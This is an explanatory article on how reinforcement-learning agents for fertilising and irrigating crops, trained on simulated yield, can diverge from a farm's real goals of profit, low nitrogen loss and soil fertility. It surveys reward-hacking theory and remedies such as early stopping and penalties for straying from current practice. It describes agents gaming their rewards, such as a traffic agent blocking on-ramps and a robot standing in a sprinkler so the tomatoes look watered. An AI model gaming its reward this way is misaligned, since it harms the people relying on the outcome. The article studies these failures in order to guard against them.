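# When a farming agent is scored on simulated yield: how the score comes apart from the farm's real objective, and how to guard against it

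## How a farming decision becomes a score to be maximised

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that earn a high numerical score. *gym-DSSAT* (Gautron, Padrón and colleagues, 2022) traces the first attempt to use it in farming to 1999, when an agent learned to sow and fertilise wheat in a simulator but failed to beat an expert's plan. Newer agents decide when to fertilise and irrigate, which crop to plant next, or how warm to keep a greenhouse. Nearly all of them learn inside crop simulators, and the score is usually the simulated harvest or something close to it. But a farm also has to earn money year after year, keep its soil fertile and lose little nitrogen to water and air, and an agent can increase the harvest while all of these get worse.

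### One simulated wheat season

*Adaptive fertilizer management for optimizing nitrogen use efficiency with constrained reinforcement learning* (Baja, Kallenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up, in which an agent fertilises a simulated field of winter wheat at Lelystad in the Netherlands. The field isn't irrigated, so the agent decides only how much nitrogen to spread and when.

The season runs in weekly steps from a fixed sowing date to a fixed harvest date. Each week the agent receives twenty numbers. Most describe the crop and the soil, including the plant's stage of development, its leaf area, the weight of grain so far, the nitrate and ammonium in the ground, the soil moisture, the nitrogen already lost and the number of doses already given. Three describe the past week's rain, sunshine and minimum temperature. The agent then picks one of nine doses, from 0 to 80 kg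 of nitrogen per hectare in steps of ten. In most weeks the best dose is zero. The simulator applies the dose, computes the next seven days of growth and returns twenty updated numbers. At harvest the agent receives its reward, which in this case depends on the grain yield and on how much nitrogen entered and left the field.

Each run from sowing to harvest is called an episode. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to turn the twenty numbers into a dose. Here the policy is a neural network, and its choices are close to random at first. A second network learns to predict how much reward is still to come from a given situation. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make a dose more likely in similar weeks if it led to more reward than predicted, and less likely if it led to less.

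Gautron and colleagues compare the process to the children's game in which a searcher hears "hotter" or "colder" after every move. The wheat agent's task is harder because it gets feedback only once, after the last move. To make up for the missing feedback, Baja and colleagues add a training bonus for reaching unfamiliar conditions.

In symbols, let $r_t$ be the reward in week $t$ and $T$ the last week of the season. Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

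$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the weather and soil conditions that the agent may meet. Whatever the designer wants from the agent has to enter through $r_t$ or through a separate limit on its actions. If nitrogen leaching appears in neither, two policies with the same yield and very different leaching get exactly the same score.

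Designers can also spread the reward over the season. *CropGym* (Overweg, Berghuijs and Athanasiadis, 2021) gives a weekly reward equal to the growth in grain minus a penalty for fertiliser. This helps less than one might expect, because grain fills only after flowering. In the paper's version of standard Dutch practice, farmers apply 60 kg per hectare on each of 3 March, 31 March and 5 May. The penalty for a March dose is immediate, but the benefit appears months later, mixed with the effects of the other doses and of the weather in between.

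The true objective is what the farmer and others affected by the farm want. The reward is a proxy, a measurable quantity such as simulated yield that replaces the true objective in training.

### What the simulator computes, and why training happens there

A crop model is a program that uses the weather, the soil and the farmer's actions to calculate how a crop grows. Modellers have built them since the 1950s, according to *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations* (2022). The Lelystad study uses an established one, WOFOST (World Food Studies).

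The model calculates crop growth one day at a time. It converts the light that leaves intercept into new plant matter, reduces the amount if water or nitrogen runs short, and divides the rest among roots, stems, leaves and grain according to the crop's stage of development. Roots deplete the water and nitrogen in the soil, decaying organic matter releases more nitrogen, and rain can wash nitrate out of the roots' reach. The Lelystad version has seven soil layers and takes its settings from Dutch field experiments.

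Weather is an outside input that the agent cannot change. Baja and colleagues train their agent on randomly generated weather that resembles the Lelystad station's records, and test it on 39 years of actual weather.

An agent sees only a small part of the simulator's state. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025), a later simulator also built on WOFOST, has 203 crop and soil variables and seven weather variables, but it passes only a handful to the agent because most would be impossible or too expensive for a farmer to measure.

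Farming agents are trained in simulators mainly because they need far more seasons than a real field can provide. Each training run at Lelystad took 3 million weekly steps. A wheat season lasts less than a year, so that is more than 57,000 harvests, and a real field gives one a year. Real experiments are also laborious and expensive, as *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2022) points out, and Overweg and colleagues add that so many things vary at once in a field trial that it is hard to tell what caused the result. An agent that learns by trial and error also makes mistakes, which Solow and colleagues say are likely to kill crops and degrade soil in a real field but do no damage in a simulator.

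In March 2025 Wageningen University & Research, in *AI in farming is useful for looking ahead 50 years* (2025), announced field trials on winter wheat in Lithuania in which an AI model would calculate when to apply fertiliser and how much. These followed an earlier test in Spain. But such trials test a finished tool for a season, so they cannot supply the tens of thousands of seasons needed to train one.

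Crop models were not written with learning agents in mind. The user of a standard model enters the whole season's plan in advance, the program runs through to maturity, and the results come out at the end. A training environment is a layer of software that stops the model at every step, passes the observations to the agent and feeds the chosen action back in. Five of them matter for what follows:

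- CropGym, by Overweg and colleagues, covers nitrogen fertilising of winter wheat in weekly steps; the Lelystad season runs in a later version of it.
- gym-DSSAT, by Gautron and colleagues, lets an agent fertilise or irrigate maize day by day in DSSAT, a crop model with three decades of development behind it. It is still in use: the code for *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection* (2026) runs on it.
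- CyclesGym, which Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues (2022) present in *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym*, simulates several years in a row, so that an agent can plan rotations of maize and soybean as well as fertiliser.
- WOFOSTGym, by Solow and colleagues, offers 23 annual crops and two perennial ones, on one farm or several.
- GreenLight-Gym, by van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma (2024), in *GreenLight-Gym*, simulates a tomato greenhouse in which the agent controls heating, carbon dioxide, lamps, vents and screens.

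### What the farm actually wants

No single document lays down a farm's true objective, and two neighbours might weigh its parts differently. Still, most of it comes down to five things that somebody could measure:

- Profit over several years, in euros per hectare. The farmer lives on it and the bank lends against it. Turchetta and colleagues take profit as their reward because it decides whether farmers adopt a practice at all.
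- Nitrogen losses, in kilograms per hectare. Nitrate that leaches into waterways can starve them of oxygen, which is a problem for everyone downstream, and soil bacteria turn some of the excess into nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. Regulators act for both groups.
- Water use, in millimetres of irrigation. The farmer pays for the pumping, and everyone else who draws on the same aquifer has less.
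- Soil fertility, which one can track through organic matter and the stock of nitrogen in the ground. It matters most to whoever works the field in twenty years, who may be somebody else.
- The risk of a bad year, for example the profit in the worst season out of ten. A farmer with debts may care about this more than about the average.

The last item conflicts with the formula for $J(\pi)$. Because $J$ is an average, a policy that produces 9 tonnes per hectare every year scores the same as one that alternates between 12 and 6, even though the second could bankrupt the farm.

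Nitrogen needs to be tracked separately because it affects both pollution and soil fertility. The nitrogen surplus is the nitrogen supplied to the field minus the nitrogen removed in the grain. Nitrogen use efficiency (NUE) is the nitrogen removed divided by the nitrogen supplied. The supply includes nitrogen from fertiliser, seed and the air. If a hectare receives 200 kg and the grain removes 160 kg, the surplus is 40 kg and the NUE is 0.8. If it receives 120 kg and the grain removes 140 kg, the surplus is −20 kg and the NUE is about 1.17. The extra 20 kg comes from the soil's reserves, which agronomists call soil mining, and a field can sustain this only for a limited time.

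A surplus can therefore be too small as well as too large. The EU Nitrogen Expert Panel, whose guidelines Baja and colleagues follow, sets the desirable NUE between 0.5 and 0.9 and the desirable surplus between 0 and 80 kg per hectare; the Lelystad study lowers the upper limit on surplus to 40. Both targets are ranges, whereas when yield is the score, a higher yield is always better.

The parts of the objective also depend on the period over which they are measured. Turchetta and colleagues give the example of one field over two years. Growing fertilised maize in both years earns well but pollutes a good deal, while growing soybean in both years pollutes little but earns less. Soybean followed by maize earns well with less pollution, because soybean plants fix nitrogen from the air and the maize then needs less fertiliser. An agent whose episode ends with the first harvest would not learn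 the benefit of this rotation.

### Why yield became the usual score

Researchers had decent reasons for choosing yield, even though it looks crude against a list like this. Crop models produce it directly, and predicting it is one of their main uses. WOFOST, for example, is part of the European Union's system for forecasting harvests. Yield is measured in tonnes per hectare, so results can be compared across studies. Profit depends on prices, which change, so Baja and colleagues had to fix grain and fertiliser prices at their 2020 levels to calculate it. A weighted sum of yield, leaching and fertiliser use is hard to construct because, as Turchetta and colleagues point out, the quantities have no common unit and nobody has a good intuition for the weights.

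Most importantly, yield is what the farmer sells. WOFOSTGym (Solow et al.) makes yield the default reward on the grounds that profitability drives adoption, and cites CyclesGym for this, although CyclesGym scores profit itself. Yield here is a proxy for profit, which is only one part of the farm's real objective.

Studies of automated farm decisions often score yield, but rarely yield alone. *Towards Fully Automated Decision-Making Systems for Greenhouse Control* (Liu, Choi and Liu, 2025) tabulates the objectives of fourteen earlier studies, eleven of which list higher yield. Three pursue only yield, five add lower costs, two add lower costs and less nitrate leaching, and one sets a limit on nitrogen. Neither soil fertility nor the risk of a bad year appears in the table. More recently, *NDRL* (2025), on irrigating and fertilising cotton, starts from yield and adds bonuses and penalties for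 water and nitrogen use. Greenhouse researchers more often score money, perhaps because heating and lighting bills are so large. Van Laatum and colleagues score the value of the fruit minus the cost of heat, light and carbon dioxide, with penalties when the indoor climate leaves its limits.

### Goodhart's law

The general worry about scores of this kind is known as Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation. Each chose the measure of money that had until then moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets.

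The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked on this at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that year. His own account, republished as *Goodhart's law* (2018), gives the original wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He meant it as a humorous throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

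The popular wording is stronger than Goodhart's own. He described a regularity, a link between two quantities that people had observed while nobody was trying to change either. In his field, the link tends to break because people change their behaviour once they know the target. Wheat doesn't react to targets, but a link can also fail without any gaming. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define the problem broadly enough to include that case: a metric that can improve a system is used so much that further optimisation is ineffective or harmful.

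Wheat yield and income are closely linked on ordinary farms, where growers pay for their own fertiliser and seldom stray far from local practice. An agent in a simulator can try any fertiliser dose in any week, thousands of times. If its reward is yield alone, its score rises as long as more nitrogen adds any grain, even when the last 50 kg of nitrogen costs more than the extra grain will sell for.

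## Why maximising an imperfect score can make the real outcome worse

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a farm has to choose one of three fertiliser plans. Yield is in tonnes per hectare. Each unit of nitrogen lost does as much harm to the farm and its neighbours as losing half a tonne of grain, so a plan's true value is its yield minus half its nitrogen loss.

| Plan | Yield | Loss | True value |
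|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Medium | 9 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Heavy | 10 | 8 | 6 |

An agent rewarded for yield moves from the light plan to the medium plan and then to the heavy one as it gets better at its task. Moving to the medium plan adds 5 tonnes of grain and 3 units of loss, which raises the true value by 3.5. Moving on to the heavy plan adds 1 more tonne but 5 more units of loss, so the true value falls by 1.5. The agent is correctly maximising its reward, which rises with both moves, so a designer who watched only the reward would miss the fall in true value. This is a Goodhart failure, in which optimising the proxy first improves the true objective and then, past some point, worsens it.

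Whether maximising the score makes the real outcome worse depends on how much the missing term matters. If a unit of loss counted for less than a fifth of a tonne of grain, the heavy plan would be best on both measures and the agent could maximise yield without doing harm. So a score doesn't have to be perfect, but it is hard to know beforehand how imperfect it can be.

### Why the true value rises first and falls later

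Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the pattern with geometry. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a long list of numbers that records how often the policy takes each action in each situation. For situation $s$ and action $a$ the entry is

$$\eta^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the agent is in situation $s$ at step $t$ and takes action $a$ there. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. For the wheat agent at Lelystad, one entry would record how often it spreads 40 kg on a field in one particular condition.

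With this description, a policy's return (its average total reward) becomes a simple sum. Multiply each entry by the reward for that situation and action, then add everything up:

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \eta^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

The return is therefore a linear function of the occupancy measure, so a step of a given length and direction changes the return by the same amount wherever the step starts.

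The set of possible occupancy measures is also convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of them contains only possible ones. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the set is a polytope, a flat-faced solid that can have many dimensions. Its corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in the same situation, and its faces exist because no action can have a negative frequency.

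Training on a reward amounts to moving through this solid in the direction that raises the reward fastest. Karwowski and colleagues project the directions for the proxy and the true reward onto the solid, which discards differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies. The angle between the projected directions measures how much the two rewards disagree. If the angle is zero, they rank all policies identically.

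If the angle is below 90 degrees and training starts inside the solid, the true return at first rises along with the proxy. Eventually the path reaches a face it cannot cross, and turns to follow that face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. If that direction leads away from the true objective, the true return falls. A long path meets many faces, and the true return may start to fall at any of these turns.

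For the three fertiliser plans, the solid is a triangle with one plan at each corner. An untrained agent that picks each plan a third of the time gets an average yield of 7.67 and a true value of 5.83. The fastest way to raise yield is to move probability from the light plan to the other two, with four parts going to the medium plan for every seven to the heavy plan. Yield and true value both rise until the light plan's probability reaches zero. The agent is then on an edge of the triangle, choosing the medium plan five times in eleven and the heavy plan six times in eleven, and the true value is 6.68. After that, it can raise yield only by replacing the medium plan with the heavy one, and the true value falls to 6 by the time it always chooses the heavy plan.

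The angle between yield and true value in this example is about 34 degrees. Yield would be a harmless score only if nitrogen losses cost so little that the angle was less than 9 degrees. Karwowski and colleagues find more generally that true value is less likely to fall when the angle is smaller. They also prove that along the steepest path the proxy rises more slowly, per unit of distance, after each turn. The path keeps less and less of its original direction, so a fall in true value becomes more likely the longer training goes on. Real training algorithms only roughly follow the steepest path, so the geometry explains a tendency but doesn't predict what any one agent will do.

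### How often it happens

To find out how common the pattern is, Karwowski and colleagues built thousands of small artificial tasks. These included grids of up to 14 by 14 squares in which an agent walks to a goal, grids with a cliff along one edge, trees of branching choices, and tasks with random rules for moving between as many as 512 situations. For each task they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward, and gradually blended it into the other to get ten proxies, each further from the true reward than the last. They optimised each proxy at 27 strengths, from weak to almost complete, and recorded the true return.

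Across 30,400 data points, the true return rose to a peak and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments, so this failure is common but far from universal.

The 19.3% figure doesn't estimate the chance that a fertilising agent goes wrong. The rewards were random, whereas people choose yield because it already tracks the farmer's goals, and the tasks were far smaller than a crop model. The drops were milder in agents that gave little weight to later rewards, but on a farm such an agent would also give little weight to how its decisions affect next year's soil.

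### Stopping before the fall

If the true return rises before it falls, a designer could stop training near the peak. The designer can't see the true return, but Karwowski and colleagues show that it's enough to know an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between proxy and true reward. After each step from policy $\pi_i$ to $\pi_{i+1}$, compare the gain in the proxy with the distance that the occupancy measure has moved, and stop as soon as

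$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert .$$

Here $R_1$ is the proxy and $M$ is the projection onto the solid. The proxy can rise no faster than $\lVert M R_1 \rVert$, and it rises at this rate until the path meets a face. While the proxy's actual rate of increase stays above the threshold, every reward within $\theta$ of the proxy is also rising, including the true one. Below the threshold, at least one reward that could be the true one would fall.

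In the triangle of fertiliser plans, the proxy first rises at a rate of 4.55, then at only 0.71 along the edge. The threshold for 34 degrees is 2.56, so the rule stops the agent exactly where it reaches the edge, at a true value of 6.68. Stopping there keeps the true value from falling to 6, but the agent misses the medium plan, which has a true value of 7.5, because its path never reaches that plan.

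The rule prevented the drop in every experiment, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the task. The loss arises because the rule guards against the worst case. It stops when only one of the candidate true rewards is about to fall, even though most of the others would keep rising. If the farm's real objective is one of those that would keep rising, stopping gives up a gain.

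The bigger obstacle is that nobody knows the angle for a real farm. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it with some costly but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgement. If the estimate is too low, the agent can in the worst case do as much damage as one trained without early stopping. If it's too high, training ends sooner than necessary. Occupancy measures also take a lot of work to estimate for an agent that receives twenty continuously varying numbers a week.

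It may be easier to measure the true objective directly at several strengths of optimisation and look for the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports this with a proof that, if a single parameter controls the strength of optimisation and certain general conditions hold, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. A designer who sees the true reward begin to fall then knows that optimising harder won't help. The conditions hold for two methods of choosing among a language model's answers. The true reward of a crop policy that learns over millions of steps may have several peaks, but recording simulated leaching as well as yield during training would still take little extra work.

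*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies the extreme case of a very capable agent in a complex environment that pursues a fixed score based only on outcomes. It gives conditions under which such an agent does far worse than one acting at random, and proves that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the disaster and produces something valuable. A fertilising agent that can only choose among nine doses has little room for such a catastrophe, but the result follows a familiar pattern in which competence causes the harm and an intermediate level of it gives the best outcome.

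### Whether any imperfect score is safe to maximise

Early stopping accepts that the score is flawed. A designer might prefer to find a simpler score that can never mislead, even if it leaves things out. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a score exists. They count a proxy and a true reward as hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

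$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Yield and true value are hackable in this sense because the heavy plan has a higher yield than the medium plan but a lower true value. If no two plans are ranked in opposite orders like this, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing it cannot lower the true return.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable in only two cases. Either it gives every policy the same score, which makes it useless, or it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, in which case it's not a simplification. The reason is again linearity. If two non-constant linear functions on a set with volume don't increase in the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic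 policies doesn't help, because both sets still have volume.

Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies, by contrast, allows some useful proxy that never ranks two policies the wrong way round. For the three plans, suppose the score is yield up to a cap of 9 tonnes, so the light plan gets 4 and the medium and heavy plans both get 9. This score ignores nitrogen loss and can't separate the medium plan from the heavy one, but it never ranks two plans the wrong way round. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem, that the policies' occupancy measures must not all lie on one line. It also extends the theory from wrong rewards to wrong simulators, for which even a finite list gives no such guarantee.

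The capped score fails once the agent is allowed to mix plans. Using the medium plan 90% of the time and the light plan the rest scores 8.5, which is lower than the heavy plan's 9, even though the mix has a higher true value (7.15 compared with 6).

For farming, this favours software that picks from a short list of approved fertiliser calendars over a network that assigns a probability to every dose in every week. The advantage is smaller than it looks, because the theorem proves that a safe score exists but doesn't show how to find it. Setting the cap at 9 tonnes required already knowing that the heavy plan was no better than the medium one.

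Skalse and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that leaving things out of a score is harmless only if everything omitted, taken together, matters less than any single thing the score includes. Their example is a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning two of them is safe as long as it either cleans a room or doesn't. Rewarding it for cleaning only one is unsafe, because the robot would rather clean that room than the other two together. Yield omits most of what a farm wants, so it seems unlikely to pass this test.

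Skalse and colleagues count a score as hackable if any change in the agent's behaviour could raise the score while making the real outcome worse, however small the harm and however unlikely the agent is to find that change. They call this definition arguably too strict. Their theorem rules out a general guarantee that raising the score never harms the farm, but an agent trained on yield may still do well.

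### Judging the agent against ordinary practice

A practical definition should ignore reversals that never occur. The angle that Karwowski and colleagues use has a similar drawback because it gives equal weight to every situation and action, including field conditions that occur on no farm. The angle between yield and income could be large even if the two rose and fell together on every farm in the Netherlands.

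Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a reference policy, such as what people do now. They count a reward as a reasonable proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy.

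One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars can smooth the flow of human drivers. The true objective is short journey times, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. But an agent that maximises average speed learns to block the motorway's on-ramps, so the cars on the motorway speed up while those on the ramps wait indefinitely. Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so ordinary traffic would not have revealed the flaw.

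In a farm example, 20 of 100 farms use the light plan, 75 the medium plan and 5 the heavy plan. Across these farms, yield and true value have a correlation of 0.94, and the average true value is 6.7. An agent that maximises yield chooses the heavy plan, whose true value of 6 is below that average, so it has hacked its reward. If most of the farms used the light plan, the same choice would count as an improvement. Under this definition, an agent hacks its reward only if the farm would have been better off without the agent, so it can avoid reward hacking without choosing the best plan.

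It also leads to a remedy. Let $G_{\text{true}}$ be the new policy's gain in true return over the reference policy, and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ its gain in proxy return, each divided by the standard deviation of that reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{G_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

The term $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's occupancy measure departs from the reference policy's. It's zero if they match, and it grows quickly if the agent often does something that is rare under the reference policy. If the right-hand side is positive, the true return has definitely improved. So the agent should maximise the proxy minus a penalty for departure:

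$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-r^2},$$

where $J_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy return and $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. The better the correlation, the smaller the penalty. On the 100 farms $\lambda$ comes to 0.68. The heavy plan, which only 5 farms use, then loses 2.96 from its yield of 10 and scores 7.04. The medium plan loses 0.39 and scores 8.61. The best policy of all under the penalised score uses the medium plan about nine times in ten and the heavy plan otherwise. Its true value is 7.35, well above the farms' average, although the agent never received any information about nitrogen loss except the correlation.

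Laidlaw and colleagues tried the penalty in five settings. One was training a language model. For the other four, the table below gives the median true return over five training runs; higher is better. In the pandemic test, the agent sets lockdown rules, and its proxy leaves out the political damage they cause. In the glucose test, it gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. In the last test, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered.

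| Test | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The agent did worse than the reference policy every time without a penalty and better every time with the penalty on occupancy, though in the pandemic test the penalised agent achieved only a small part of the possible gain.

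The "penalty on actions" column shows a simpler method that compares only the actions the agent's policy and the reference policy take in the same situation. It failed to beat the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose tests. An agent that gives slightly less insulin than normal at each dose stays close to normal treatment in its actions, but after many doses the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Similarly, a policy that spreads a little less nitrogen than usual every spring seems harmless in any one year, but over decades of simulation it can leave the soil poorer than any in the records. A penalty on occupancy would detect this change because it takes the state of the field into account.

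These results are encouraging, but they slightly overstate how well the method works. The table gives the best penalty strength for each test, and choosing it requires knowing the true return. The formula for $\lambda$ avoids this only if the correlation with the true reward is known. The reference policy must also vary. If every farm spread exactly 60 kg on the same three dates, the reference policy would never use any other schedule, and the bound would not apply to one. Records from a few hundred farms with different practices would work better. An agent that stays close to current practice will also keep its faults, so if the farms in the records are depleting their soil, the agent will too.

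Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) refine the method in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They train the agent to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that still has the required correlation with the proxy. The objective is again the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy, but the penalty has a different strength and a slightly different form. In tests in five environments, this gave better worst-case returns than the original method. They also note that the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward could be in situations the reference policy never visits.

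One version of the method seems well suited to farming. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities with unknown weights. This is roughly the position of someone who can measure yield, leaching and water use but can't say how to trade them off. An agronomist could then read the worst-case weights to see which quantity would do the most harm if ignored.

Another approach is to correct the proxy itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking and proves that its repaired proxy is no longer hackable relative to the reference policy.

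### How the link between score and goal breaks

The geometry applies to any proxy and any goal, so it doesn't explain why a particular score fails on a particular farm. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several mechanisms by which a proxy can fail, and a guard against one may do nothing against another.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest and can't be avoided. The score equals the goal plus some random error, so picking the highest score also picks a large error. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 fertiliser plans through a simulator, each with the weather of a single season, and keeps the one with the highest yield. The winner is probably a good plan that also had good weather. If the plans' true average yields have a standard deviation of 0.5 tonnes, the luck of the weather has one of 1 tonne, and both follow a bell curve, then the true share of any advantage is

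$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 1^2} = 0.2.$$

A plan that scores 2 tonnes above average is expected to be only about 0.4 tonnes better than average, though it is still the best choice available. If each plan's score is averaged over 39 independent seasons, a plan with the same 2-tonne lead is expected to be about 1.8 tonnes better.

Large, rare errors are more dangerous than small, common ones. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the error's distribution, meaning how often extreme errors occur. When the tail is long, the highest scores are mostly error, and pushing the score further can become useless or harmful. Ordinary weather luck is unlikely to produce errors that extreme, but a fault in the scoring code that occasionally credits a plan with an impossible harvest could.

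Their analysis treats the error as independent of the goal, an assumption that Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising as the score rises, even though the correlation between them fades among the top scores. They call this the benign case. They also construct an example in which the largest errors go with the lowest values of the goal, so maximising the score drives the goal to its minimum. In that example a thinner tail makes the goal fall faster, so a designer can't judge the danger from the size of the errors alone. Whether the most overrated plans are also the worst ones matters just as much. This is partly true in the table of fertiliser plans, where yield overstates the value of the heavy plan by 4 and that of the medium plan by only 1.5.

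In extremal Goodhart, the search for a high score leads to conditions in which the usual relationship between the score and the real objective no longer holds. For example, among farms with a nitrogen use efficiency between 0.5 and 0.9, a higher figure usually means that less nitrogen escapes to water and air. But an agent that keeps raising the figure will pass 1, where harvests remove more nitrogen than the farm adds and the soil is being mined.

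*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation. A statistician can correct for random error using data from ordinary farms, but those data can't reveal a sharp change beyond their range. More seasons of weather wouldn't guard against extremal failures, but staying near a reference policy does, because it keeps the agent where the relationship between the score and the real outcome is known to hold.

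Causal Goodhart arises when the agent changes the score in a way that bypasses the goal. Fields with a dense canopy in April might tend to yield well because fertile soil and good rain produce both the leaves and the grain. A designer who doesn't want to wait until harvest could therefore reward the agent for leaf area in April. The agent would learn to produce leaves with a heavy early dose of nitrogen, which supplies neither the fertile soil nor the rain. Leaf area would still be useful for picking the most promising of several fields already growing. It fails only when the agent starts trying to increase it, so a designer can't detect the problem by checking the correlation in old farm records, however many there are.

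Manheim and Garrabrant also describe adversarial Goodhart, in which someone with a different goal exploits the score. A fertiliser company that also sold the decision software would have such a goal.

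## What simulated yield leaves out: costs, pollution and the soil's future

Yield as a score leaves out, first of all, what it costs to produce. Suppose that a hectare of wheat responds to nitrogen according to

$$Y(N) = 5000 + 40N - 0.08N^2,$$

where $N$ is the dose and $Y$ the grain yield, both in kg per hectare. The numbers are invented, but the shape is realistic, because the first kilograms of nitrogen add a lot of grain and later ones add less. Grain sells for €0.18 per kg and nitrogen costs €1 per kg. Profit here means grain income minus the cost of nitrogen.

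One more kilogram of nitrogen adds $40 - 0.16N$ kg of grain. This falls to zero at a dose of 250 kg, which is where an agent rewarded for yield would stop. Profit peaks earlier, where the extra grain is worth exactly the €1 that the nitrogen costs:

$$0.18\,(40 - 0.16N) = 1, \qquad N \approx 215.$$

The last 35 kg of nitrogen cost €35 and add 98 kg of grain, worth about €18. If each kilogram of nitrogen also does €1 of damage to water and air, its full cost is €2 per kg, and the best dose falls to about 180 kg.

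The table below adds the nitrogen surplus, on the assumptions that grain is 1.8% nitrogen and that fertiliser is the only supply.

| Dose (kg) | Yield (kg) | Profit (€) | Surplus (kg) | Profit minus damage (€) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 9,608 | 1,549 | 7 | 1,369 |
| 215 | 9,902 | 1,567 | 37 | 1,352 |
| 250 | 10,000 | 1,550 | 70 | 1,300 |

Agronomists call the dose with the highest profit the economic optimum. *An environmental and economic assessment on the impact of possible reductions* (2025), from Ireland's farm research agency Teagasc, confirms that official recommendations for arable crops follow this optimum and so are below the dose for maximum yield. The British farming body AHDB calculates the optimum from a break-even ratio, which its *Does it pay to cut nitrogen fertiliser?* defines as the extra yield needed to pay for one kilogram of nitrogen. In the example, the ratio is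 about 5.6.

The ratio changes with prices. According to AHDB's *Navigating nitrogen*, imported ammonium nitrate, which is 34.5% nitrogen, cost £522 a tonne at the end of March 2026, when new-crop wheat sold for £182. That makes the ratio about 8.3, which would lower the optimum on the example curve to 198 kg. The farming magazine CPM (2026) reports that, for real British crops at these prices, AHDB's calculator suggested cutting nitrogen by around 35 kg per hectare. UW–Madison Extension's *Four Ways to Efficiently Manage Nitrogen When Costs are High* (2026) gives a maize example in which the optimum falls from 204 to 184 kg per hectare when nitrogen doubles in price relative to grain.

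A reward can include the cost of nitrogen but set it far too low. *To Measure or Not* (2025) trains an agent on Dutch winter wheat with a reward that subtracts 2 kg of grain for every kilogram of nitrogen. On the example curve, this agent would spread about 238 kg, almost as much as one rewarded for yield alone. Two kilograms of grain would be a more plausible price for a kilogram of fertiliser, only about a third of which is nitrogen.

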